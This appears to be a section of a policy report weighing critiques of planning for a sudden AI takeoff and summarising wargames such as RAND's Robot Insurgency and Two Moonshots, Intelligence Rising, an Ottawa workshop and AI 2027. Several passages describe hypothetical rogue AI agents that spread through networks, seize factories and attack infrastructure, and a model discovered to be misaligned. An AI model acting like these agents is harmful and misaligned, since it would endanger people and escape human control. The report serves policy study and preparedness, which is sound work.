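Critics argue that planning for a sudden takeoff can do harm even if it is the cheap precaution its supporters describe. A government that prepares for superintelligence may weaken its defences against more ordinary dangers, misjudge what is likely, neglect the harm AI already does, or frighten a rival into a race. Some critics also think a takeoff won't happen, or that it would change the world much more slowly than believers expect.

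### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest alternative to the takeoff view. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy enormously but took decades to do so.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI changes society into four steps, and argues that each has its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and use spreads until organisations and laws change around it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around production lines, so nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first power station and a visible rise in productivity. The program AlphaZero learned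 to play games like chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learned from their own driving, but this took over two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill people.

Most objections to a takeoff concern whether AI research could speed up that much. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is meant to hold even if it does. They think both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its use, so how fast laboratories make progress matters much less than how fast hospitals, banks and courts adopt the results. They also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, since people who use AI become more capable as AI improves. They expect AI never to do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, for example, because chance limits how well anyone can do.

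Their stronger argument against planning is about policy. Defences against superintelligence often involve nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. This can conflict with defences against ordinary misuse and accidents, which depend more on resilience (the ability to absorb harm and recover) and so often involve spreading AI more widely.

| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If a takeoff happens |
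|---|---|---|
| Early warning systems, transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government | Helps | Helps |
| Openly released models, several competing regulators | Helps, because more people can build defences | May make superintelligence harder to control |
| Licences for powerful models, bans on open ones | Harms, because power is concentrated and everyone depends on the same few models | May help to contain superintelligence |

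A government that adopted every measure in the bottom row would have made its society more fragile for no benefit if AI then developed slowly, like an ordinary technology. For example, if every hospital relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all.

Narayanan and Kapoor call measures like those in the top row "no regret" policies. They also recommend those in the middle row, but cautiously, and want governments to be better prepared to change course if AI's trajectory changes. That preparation would require much of what a takeoff plan contains. Officials would have to decide which signs count as a change of trajectory and which policies they would then reverse. Even then, they couldn't recall an open model that people had already downloaded.

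The essay's conclusions are also broader than its scope. It describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, which justifies giving slow futures most of the space in a set of scenarios, but not leaving out a fast one. They exclude military AI, where a government might use a new system without waiting for the rest of the economy. Slow adoption also offers little protection against the feedback loop behind a takeoff, in which AI speeds up AI development, because the company that develops the AI is also its first user. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including slow adoption and the view that governments shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough.

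### What the sceptics conceded in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework but clarified its limits. In May 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of safety. In the reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They explain that slow adoption was their argument about jobs, while their argument about misuse already depended, in their 2025 essay, on the balance between attackers and defenders and on how much resilience society builds. They expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

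They still favour building resilience over restricting access to AI. They argue that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay access by a few months at most unless governments kept tightening them. AI also has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear nonproliferation relied on. They accept that limits on access might help in the short run. They also admit that governments have invested little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. This lack of investment weakens their case, because a takeoff plan shouldn't have to compete with a resilience programme that has mostly not been implemented.

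In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Narayanan thinks companies could achieve some form of this in the laboratory, but distinguishes recursive self-improvement from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and says that none of the four implies another. A superintelligence meant to cure cancer would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

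That example is a strong argument against expecting a cure within months of a takeoff, but a weaker one against the scenario considered here, which requires only that AI exceed the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An AI could design better drugs than any chemist even if all of those drugs still had to wait for trials. It could also do things that need no trial, such as breaking into computer networks.

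By September, Narayanan was arguing that even when AI does every task people can specify, people will still do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to write down. Narayanan therefore disagreed with some readers who took Anthropic's published estimates of how much of its research AI leads as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. The need for human work slows research, which Narayanan welcomed because it gives people regular chances to check what AI is doing. Fully closed-loop self-improvement would remove those chances, and Narayanan called it a more important and more tractable target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses.

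The dispute has narrowed. The 2025 essay argued that the risks of AI came mainly from how it is used. Eighteen months later Narayanan, who co-wrote it, was worried about a process that could run entirely inside a laboratory. He still rejects a sudden takeoff as a forecast. But a foresight team could agree with him entirely and still write a scenario in which a company is about to close the loop and a government has to decide whether to let it.

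### The philosophical case against an explosion

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue about what happens outside the laboratory, while the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the growth of intelligence inside it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* challenges the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, chips are approaching physical limits, and intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

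The last reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If that pattern holds, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

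Thorstad also warns against assuming that a trend will keep accelerating just because it has so far. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted the data at the time and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

A large part of the paper examines the arguments of believers, including Bostrom's. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty of improvement

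If effort grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence and difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that doubling the AI's intelligence halves the difficulty of each further unit of improvement. Intelligence then grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom defends the assumption with the history of computing, in which capacity doubled every 18 months with what he takes to be roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort wasn't constant, because the research needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

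This is a good objection to Bostrom's version, but it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate. In the equation used earlier, progress accelerates if the return to effort, a, exceeds the rate at which ideas get harder to find, b. Bostrom's reading of history amounts to setting b at zero. Thorstad shows that b is above zero, which nearly everyone who models a takeoff now accepts, but whether b exceeds a is still an open question.

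The paper leaves room for a sudden takeoff in two other ways. First, Thorstad is arguing about AI that exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice, and superintelligence as this report defines it could fall far short of that. Thorstad even allows that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Second, Thorstad challenges believers to produce a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. The length of software tasks AI can finish, as measured by METR, has grown exponentially, so it is at least a candidate. But computing power has also grown exponentially, and a task that takes twice as long may not need twice the intelligence.

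Thorstad also argues that if superintelligence is a distant prospect, later generations will know more and have more money to deal with it, and safety work designed for today's systems may not fit tomorrow's. Safety work on the rule-based AI of the 1980s, for example, would be of little use now. This argument depends on when superintelligence will arrive, which growth arguments like Thorstad's don't establish. It is still a good reason to prefer preparations that would be useful however the AI works, such as legal powers and lines of communication.

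The debate has continued into late 2026. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues against expecting an intelligence explosion soon. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, but agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Neither side has evidence that would bring the probability of a sudden takeoff close to zero or one, and a probability of a few per cent is enough to justify planning for it.

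### Do scenarios distort judgement?

Even a reasonable scenario could do harm if people believed it too readily. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found signs of this in experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts on Canada and Japan worked through detailed scenarios for those countries' futures. Spelling out a scenario made it seem more likely to them. This happened with rival scenarios too, so the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one.

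Open-minded experts who drew on many different ideas were the most prone to this. Tetlock called them foxes, and they had been the better forecasters in his main study. That is awkward for foresight offices, which try to recruit such people.

Splitting a takeoff into several detailed stories could inflate its estimated probability. In an invented example, a team starts by giving a takeoff a 10% chance and everything else 90%. It then writes three takeoff stories, one set in an American company, one in a Chinese company and one among open-source developers, and gives them 8%, 6% and 5%. Together these make 19%, but the team still gives 90% to no takeoff, so the total is 109%. If somebody notices and scales everything down to 100%, the estimate for a takeoff ends up at about 17%, seven points higher than at the start, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

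A related mistake is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would break down. One group considered a breakdown for any reason, and the other considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a breakdown. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the first group's question covered every case that the second group's did. The invasion made the breakdown easier to believe by giving it a cause.

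Detailed takeoff scenarios such as *AI 2027* can lead readers into the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman described as judging a more detailed story to be more likely than a less detailed one. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has only about a 33% chance (0.8^5). Each added step makes the story more convincing even though it lowers the probability. A reader who expects events to happen in that order, in those months, has made this mistake.

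But the arithmetic doesn't apply in the same way to a sudden takeoff in general. "AI goes from human level to superintelligence within two years" covers every route by which that could happen, and each additional route can only raise its probability. Showing that one step of *AI 2027* is unlikely is therefore little evidence against the general claim, and neither is a gripping story much evidence for it. Slow scenarios also require several specific things to happen together. The British government's Slow Burn, which combines disappointing progress with office workers who manage AI agents, is about as unlikely to come true in every detail as Take-Off.

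Tetlock's result is also a reason to include a takeoff. If spelling out a future makes it seem more likely, a set with four detailed slow futures and no fast one will make the slow ones seem too likely. It is fairer to describe all the futures in similar detail. Teams can also write down their probabilities before anyone reads a scenario, and estimate the chance of a takeoff as a whole before splitting it into stories. These steps don't remove the effect, and a minister will probably remember a vivid scenario longer than a table of probabilities. Teams that use a gripping story to get a minister's attention may also distort the minister's judgement.

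### Distraction from present harms

Many critics think the worst effect of superintelligence scenarios is that they lead officials to neglect other problems. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risk in public, quotes and examines the editorial. Also in 2023, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, warned that hype about superintelligence could misdirect policy.

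O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. If officials accept that story, they may let technology companies define the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, job losses, discrimination, surveillance and the decline of the free press will matter far more than any catastrophe.

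Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. If warnings of catastrophe distract people, participants who read them should have worried less about present harms.

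Participants in a study by Hoes and Gilardi were much more concerned about AI's immediate risks than its existential ones, even after reading apocalyptic headlines. In a University of Zurich summary, the researchers conclude that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically take attention away from present ones.

The sample is large and the result is clear, but the study measured public worry. People can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, whereas a civil servant who spends a day on superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software, and a grant for one project can't fund another. Participants also read a few headlines once, while an office might give the subject years of attention. To test the distraction claim in government, researchers would have to compare staff hours, research grants or parliamentary time before and after an office took up extreme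 risks, ideally using a similar office that didn't as a control.

Until somebody does that, the size of the request is the best guide. Adding one scenario to a set of five takes some workshop time, and the British set of 2026 included Take-Off, which itself features high unemployment, alongside four scenarios about more familiar problems. But a new agency for superintelligence would compete for the same few officials who understand AI at all. In a small government, that could be a serious drawback even if the money came from elsewhere.

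### Plans that start a race

Planning for a sudden takeoff can also help to bring one about by changing how countries behave. Suppose a government's planners conclude that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a permanent lead. Ministers then speed up their country's AI programme so that it gets there first. A rival notices and does the same, and both cut back on safety testing.

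Whether this could happen depends on what each side wants. The invented numbers in the table below show how good each result is for one country. The other country faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 2 |

Both countries would rather hold back together than win a dangerous race, but neither wants to hold back alone. In this case, a country does better on average by racing if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to race. If a leaked plan raises the rival's estimate from 40% to 60%, both may race even though neither wanted to.

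Suppose that winning alone is worth 12 instead of 8. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so the plan makes no difference. The objection is therefore strongest when countries would prefer restraint but don't trust each other, which is also when a well-designed plan could do the most good.

The best-known strategy for this situation is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence proposal published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyber-attacks at first and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They would combine deterrence with nonproliferation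 and efforts to stay competitive.

In principle, this discourages a race, because a country gains nothing from a lead that others will destroy. But it does so by making attacks on another country's territory part of normal planning. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* praises the proposal for starting a necessary debate but objects to a world in which great powers threaten preventive war to enforce controls on AI. It favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, because it assesses the dangers very differently.

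The length of the takeoff matters a great deal for deterrence. In a ten-year takeoff, a government that suspected a rival could investigate, protest and negotiate before it considered sabotage. If the takeoff lasted eight months, the government might have only a few weeks, and it would know that waiting could leave it unable to act. Deterrence would then put the most pressure on leaders when their information was worst. This doesn't show that the threat would fail, but a sudden takeoff is probably the hardest case for it.

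Some critics reject the premise that a lead would be decisive. In the July keynote, Narayanan argued that no single capability would give a country the economic rewards of AI, because these depend on years of adoption. This is a good argument about economic growth, but it is less reassuring about military or cyber power, which one agency could use without waiting for the wider economy. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026), Jackson accepts that countries will compete but makes resilience and risk management core elements of a competitive strategy. A lead would be of little value to a country that then suffered a disaster.

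Leaving the scenario out of official reports wouldn't prevent a race. Companies already say openly that they are pursuing recursive self-improvement, and a government that never discussed it would learn about the race from them. Officials have more control over what the scenario assumes than over whether companies race. A scenario that ends with a winner encourages ministers to ask how to win. Including a failed race, an accident in the leading laboratory and an agreement between rivals would let ministers compare these outcomes. Governments can also share with rivals the parts of a plan that cover accidents and communication, and keep only the rest secret.

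### Too vague to use, or too big to ignore

One remaining objection is that a takeoff is so unfamiliar that officials can do nothing with the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their exercise with planning at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial world but it would have been futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, instead suspects that the explosion is the wrong frame for discussions of AI safety, though it dominates almost all of those Smith hears in San Francisco.

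The comparison with electricity, like Vinge's wall across the future, applies to the end state. Planners can still prepare for the early stages, when people would face most of the decisions. Narayanan, though a sceptic, proposes regulating closed-loop research, which is a decision for those stages. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that fully autonomous self-improvement wasn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely, a statement Narayanan welcomed. A government could already ask who would judge whether it was safe, and what would happen if a company made that judgement for itself.

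The other form of the objection is that a takeoff would outweigh every other scenario. There would seem to be little reason to argue about pensions in 2050 if superintelligence may arrive in 2030. A planner who multiplied probabilities by enormous losses could end up judging every policy by its effect on a takeoff, which is again the problem of Pascal's mugging.

The fear that planning for a takeoff would discourage worthwhile long-term investments is exaggerated for most decisions. The possibility of a takeoff can change a choice between two policies only if one would do better than the other in a takeoff. Suppose a flood wall would save three times its cost, and that a takeoff would make it worthless. If the chance of a takeoff during the wall's life is 5%, the expected saving falls from 3 times the cost to 2.85, and the wall is still an excellent investment. At a 50% chance it falls to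 1.5, and the government should still build it. But a project that would save only 1.2 times its cost stops being worthwhile once the chance of a takeoff passes about 17%. So the scenario would rightly affect marginal projects with distant benefits.

If officials test only the decisions they would face before or during the takeoff, they can compare them on roughly the same scale as decisions about floods or cyber-attacks, because the enormous and unknowable losses would come mostly in the end state.

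Some of those early decisions are worth making even if no takeoff comes. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go. An official who agrees only about the direction, and expects AI to take over most AI research by 2040, still has to decide what companies must report about that work, though the speed determines whether the official can take five years to decide.

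## What exercises that included rapid AI progress found

Officials have already rehearsed some of these early decisions. Since 2020, researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada have run exercises with hundreds of people on imagined AI crises, AI races and sudden advances. Most exercises involve a single crisis rather than a takeoff, so they show more about how a government handles surprise than how it would keep up with AI that was improving every month.

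### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

The largest series comes from RAND. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. In each two-hour exercise, ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the group, which discusses its options and recommends what the president should do. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or changes direction, and the group decides again. Nobody needs to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many different groups.

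RAND's researchers chose this format because they expect US policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises. They think the effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with them all in advance. During each run, notetakers record which judgements the discussion depended on and which capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

RAND's Girven says the team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total in the hundreds. The table covers five of the scenarios, plus a European exercise that uses the same method.

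| Scenario | Runs | What happens | How close it comes to a takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A US company then says it has got there and asks for government support. | Stops where a takeoff might begin |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin hits the United States. Uncontrolled AI agents turn out to be behind it. | Single crisis |
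| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. | Single crisis |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 in total | AGI disrupts the economy and society. | Concerns the effects of AGI on jobs and institutions |
| European cyber exercise | 3 | Criminals exploit a government-backed AI model. A rival model with few safeguards then becomes freely available. | Single crisis |

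Two Moonshots is the most relevant exercise. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players first had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic, and then whether the American company's claim was true. Players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims for itself. They often favoured more investment and looser energy rules to help American companies, and considered giving those companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

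The players' advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously the options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about the danger to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Critics fear that planning for a takeoff could start a race, and within two hours some players in this exercise were reasoning in the way those critics fear.

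Players also disagreed about how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently. A government that hadn't settled on a definition could spend part of a short takeoff arguing about whether it had started.

In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack strikes driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Players saw the attack as an act of war if China was responsible, and wanted to deter any move against Taiwan. But if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't easily deter China and seek its help at the same time, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres.

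A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents have spread through the world's networks and begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Players in every run tried to shut down vulnerable machines, but they didn't know which ones to start with or whether the United States could organise a shutdown. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to coordinate. In two runs, players discussed what to tell the public, and some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines. Others thought this would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

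The four groups had 50 members, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, while the third had 11 analysts and one official. Both groups wanted a way to shut down selected systems and a back channel to China, so these preferences probably don't reflect the habits of one profession. The emphasis on finding the attacker is less informative, because the designers had withheld the attacker's identity and almost any group would have asked who it was.

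The same problem affects Viral Uplift. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, as one would expect during a pandemic. The participants couldn't settle whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. This disagreement is more useful because the same choice would also come up in a takeoff.

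*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on the 26 economic games RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job too fast for existing safety nets.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises that used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, developed the exercises. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers responding to attacks that misused an AI model. Their government had publicly backed the model's developer, so any action against the company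 meant admitting a mistake. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand.

RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that technology and geopolitics have hardly changed, apart from what the scenario specifies. This keeps a two-hour exercise manageable, but it also removes much of what would make a takeoff difficult to handle. In Robot Insurgency, only a week passes between turns, so players never see a defence they chose in the first turn become useless because AI has advanced.

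### Intelligence Rising

AI does improve during Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to what its designers call radically transformative AI. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began with a free-form exercise and turned it into a structured tabletop game in 2019. In the version that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, two teams play states and two play technology companies. A turn works like this:

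1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree" that sets out which advances depend on which.
2. All the teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen.
3. The facilitator works out the results together and updates each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

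The limit of two actions forces players to neglect something, as real ministers must.

Facilitators ran 43 games, totalling nearly 200 hours, between September 2020 and July 2024. An expert in eliciting judgements then questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen. In a 2024 version of the paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns, most of them discouraging.

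In the games, companies race one another and often assure governments that safety matters while giving it low priority internally. All the players try to gather researchers, computing power and data, and they constantly spy on each other. The teams usually form an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, which often reach radically transformative AI at about the same time, so there is no single winner. When one bloc falls behind, it often uses military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Some games turn violent earlier, mostly over Taiwan. The resulting chip shortage slows AI progress but doesn't stop it, and it makes the world less stable.

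In these exercises, governments tend to react late. American elections disrupt long-term strategy, while the Chinese side is generally more consistent. American leaders and companies quarrel over autonomous weapons but usually reach a deal. Cooperation on safety tends to happen only when a government imposes it, by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Deception is common even after players sign an agreement to slow down.

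These patterns come from the recollections of three people who helped design the game. Facilitators decide what happens when players act, so if spying usually works, that may be partly because facilitators expect it to. Some of the disruption attributed to elections may come from the role-play, since even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The technology tree fixes the possible advances beforehand, so the game can't provide evidence about how fast a takeoff would be.

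An exercise may still give people a feeling for a sudden takeoff. The facilitators wrote that, even after years of running games with a similar or faster pace of progress, they often struggled to accept what such a pace would mean in real life. A minister who first heard the idea in a briefing would probably struggle more than the people who designed the game.

### A workshop in Ottawa

The Canadian exercise went furthest in assuming a takeoff. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought together about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives for a day. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota of the Centre wrote up the results in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

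The scenarios combined three variables: how far AI had progressed by 2030 (five levels, from a stall to superintelligence), whether people could control it, and the number of leading developers (many, two or one). The workshop used five of the 30 possible combinations. It deliberately favoured extreme cases, on the grounds that they were harder to handle and usually neglected.

Three of the five scenarios reached superintelligence by 2030, and none stopped at AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that AGI would probably be brief, because a developer could run many copies of a human-level system at high speed and superintelligence would follow immediately or very soon. Participants therefore discussed the world after a sudden takeoff, but didn't have to decide whether one was likely.

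Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main recommendation is that governments prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years. They argue that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. They also want governments to prevent anyone from building such systems until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable.

The 30 experts had received a background paper that set out the scenarios, and the published summary draws on that literature as well as on their discussion. It is therefore not their independent verdict, and it doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views.

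Staff from Policy Horizons Canada led two of the workshop's discussion groups. Eleven months later, the office published four AI scenarios, and in none of them does AI become much more capable than people. At least a few people there had encountered the idea of superintelligence in some detail, so it's hard to argue that the scenario hadn't occurred to anyone. The staff who led the groups may have had no part in the later scenarios, or the office may have considered superintelligence and rejected it. Confidentiality wouldn't have stopped the staff from passing the idea on, because the workshop's rules protected only speakers' identities.

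The government's security officials spent a day on superintelligence, while a department that relied on the public scenarios would have planned for surveillance, dating agents and unreliable software.

### Two written scenarios

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* are stories written with the help of exercises. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The group later added a more hopeful branch, in which the leading company discovers that its best model is misaligned and shuts it down.

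The title of AI 2027 has misled some readers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but they put most of the probability on later years. Their median dates, by which each thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. AGI therefore arrives earlier in the scenario than they expected.

The scenario has been right about the direction of progress so far, but measurable progress in 2025 ran at only about two thirds to three quarters of the predicted rate. It also seems to have been wrong about how competitive the industry would be. In the scenario, one American company dominates and its rivals are three to nine months behind. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario on the group's blog, starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the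 beginning of 2026, and it places two rivals only a month behind the leader.

A company with a nine-month lead could stop for half a year to investigate a dangerous model and still be ahead, but a company with a one-month lead could not. Any government plan that depended on the leader pausing voluntarily would look much weaker if the lead were only a month. The scenario's most important predictions can't be tested yet, because its takeoff is set in 2027.

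One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a shorter scenario in August 2021, before ChatGPT. In it he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and several technical developments, though he also got many things wrong. That is a good record for one forecaster, but one success doesn't show that writing detailed stories is a reliable way to forecast.

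The AI Futures Project released the second scenario, Plan A, in July 2026 and described it as what "should happen, not what will happen". In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Plan A proposes making all AI research public so that countries can see what is going on and enforce limits. In the story, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the computing hardware that the others' AI depends on.

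The group uses the story to test its own policy. It argues that most proposals for AI look weaker once somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible account of how they would succeed. Writing such an account can reveal gaps in a plan, but it can't show that the plan's first step would happen. The group recommends the agreement and predicts only its later effects. In Intelligence Rising, rival players had to reach agreements themselves, and they often cheated. Open research might make cheating harder, but the two governments would first have to accept it.

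The scenario also leaves little time to reach the agreement, which comes about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. If such a treaty took three years to negotiate, talks would have to begin in 2026, the year the scenario came out.

### Who writes the crisis and who plays

The event that starts an exercise reflects its designer's concerns. RAND usually asks what a president's advisers would do. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that OpenAI has rehearsed how to respond if the public turns against it. Players in the two games would come away with very different lists of what needs doing.

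The players aren't a random sample either. For Robot Insurgency, RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI, then widened the search to other security agencies, people whom invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. Officials who think AGI is nonsense are less likely to be invited or to accept. Participants who ask for more preparation after these exercises may have held that view before they played.

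Few exercises compare people who worked through a scenario with similar people who didn't, though this wouldn't be hard to do. Researchers could divide 60 officials at random, take half through a sudden takeoff and the other half through ten years of steady progress, and then ask everyone to plan for the same new crisis. Judges could score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. A second check after six months would show whether anyone had changed a policy. RAND is considering a narrower comparison. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players of Robot Insurgency might be able to trace the attack quickly, to show how much that helps.

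### Findings that recur

A finding deserves more trust if it appears in exercises with different rules, players and opening events. These exercises count as three separate designs, because the European ones borrowed RAND's method. The designs aren't fully independent, since people in this field read each other's work. But the Ottawa workshop took place eight days before *AI 2027* came out, so its participants can't have been reacting to that story.

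All three designs point to a need for cooperation between rivals that is hard to arrange quickly. RAND's players wanted a channel to China in place before the crisis, and European officials found that international negotiations moved too slowly during one. The Intelligence Rising facilitators concluded that good outcomes almost always required coordination. In Ottawa, the organisers urged governments to lay the foundations for cooperation immediately, even if the leading AI powers weren't yet willing to join. People who attend such events may already favour cooperation, though RAND's players had been preparing for a possible war with China an hour before they expressed this wish.

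RAND's exercises and Intelligence Rising also both found that governments know too little about what AI companies are doing and act too late. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising describe states that are always catching up with the last generation of AI. For *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on interviews, a literature review and five more RAND exercises. They judged that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, but they think businesses and civil society could fill some of the gaps.

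In both exercises, the belief that the first to arrive would win also pushed players towards riskier choices. RAND's players only discussed such choices, but players of Intelligence Rising made them and sometimes went to war.

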